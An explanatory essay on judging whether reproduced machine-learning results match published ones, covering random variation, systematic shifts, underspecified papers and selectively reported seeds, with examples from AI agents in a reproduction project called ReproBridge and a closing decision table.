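Random variation puts one faithful run in 20, on average, outside a 95% interval, so a table of 40 independent numbers should produce about two misses. The remedy is to rerun the experiment with new seeds and average all the valid runs, including the first. Dropping the run that missed would bias the average toward a match. In *ReproBridge*, one agent's simulation got stuck, which made three results impossible to calculate. The agent refused to redo only the stuck part, because that would have meant choosing which runs to keep by their outcome.

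If the new runs agree with one another but their average stays outside the interval, the shift is systematic, and some condition differs between the teams. Taylor and Kuyatt (1994), in *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results*, note that the same source of error can be random in one measurement process and systematic in another. A software version shifts all of one team's runs in the same direction, but across 20 teams with 20 versions, these shifts look like scatter. To find the cause, the team making the new runs therefore has to change the software, the hardware or the code.

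Either team may have caused the shift. In one paper's released code, the image loader silently put all 10,000 validation images into a single category. An agent using this code got an error measure of 8.90, but after the loader was repaired it got 2.29, close to the published 2.30. In another case, the paper gave a learning rate ten times smaller than the one in the code. *ReproBridge* also used AI agents to compare the papers with their code, and the agents listed 238 contradictions affecting 669 of the published numbers. Nobody checked the whole list by hand. A contradiction shows where to look for the cause of a shift, but not how far the score moved.

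Sometimes a paper does not give enough detail to determine what experiment was run. One paper reported a distance between learned formulas and the correct ones without saying how to combine several distances into one number. An agent added them up and reported 60, while the average was 15. Another paper averaged over six criteria and five seeds, but its code did not show how. An agent used one criterion, one seed and the wrong column of the output, and got 19.7, while the paper reported 58.6. With the full procedure written down, an agent got 55.7.

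A team reproducing a paper can test each plausible reading of it and publish all the results. It shouldn't adopt whichever reading gives the published score, because with enough readings one will match by chance. Independent evidence for a reading is better. For a program that fills gaps in time series, Claude Opus 5 found an older version of the code whose architecture matched the paper, and took the missing settings from there. With those settings, the error fell from 0.153 to 0.130, inside the interval of 0.125 to 0.134.

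A published score may be accurate but higher than the method usually achieves. If the first team ran ten seeds and published only the best, a faithful new run will score lower ten times out of eleven, compared with half the time if the published score was not selected. In the review by Belz and colleagues, 59% of the reproduced scores that differed from the original were worse. They say the reason is unclear for repetitions under the same conditions, but selective publication would produce this pattern, and so would mistakes by the repeating teams, since errors in rebuilding a program usually lower its score.

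Rerunning the original seed helps separate these explanations. If that seed gives the published score but 20 other seeds average well below it, the original seed was lucky.

| What the second team finds | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One run just outside the interval, later runs inside | random variation | report the average of all valid runs |
| Runs agree with one another, but their average is outside the interval | systematic shift | compare code, data, settings and software with the original |
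| Different readings of the paper give very different scores | missing detail | ask the authors, and publish the score for each reading |
| The original seed gives the published score, and other seeds average lower | lucky original | publish the new average and its interval |
| The code doesn't run, or needs more computing than the team has | none of these | report that the result is untested, not that it failed |
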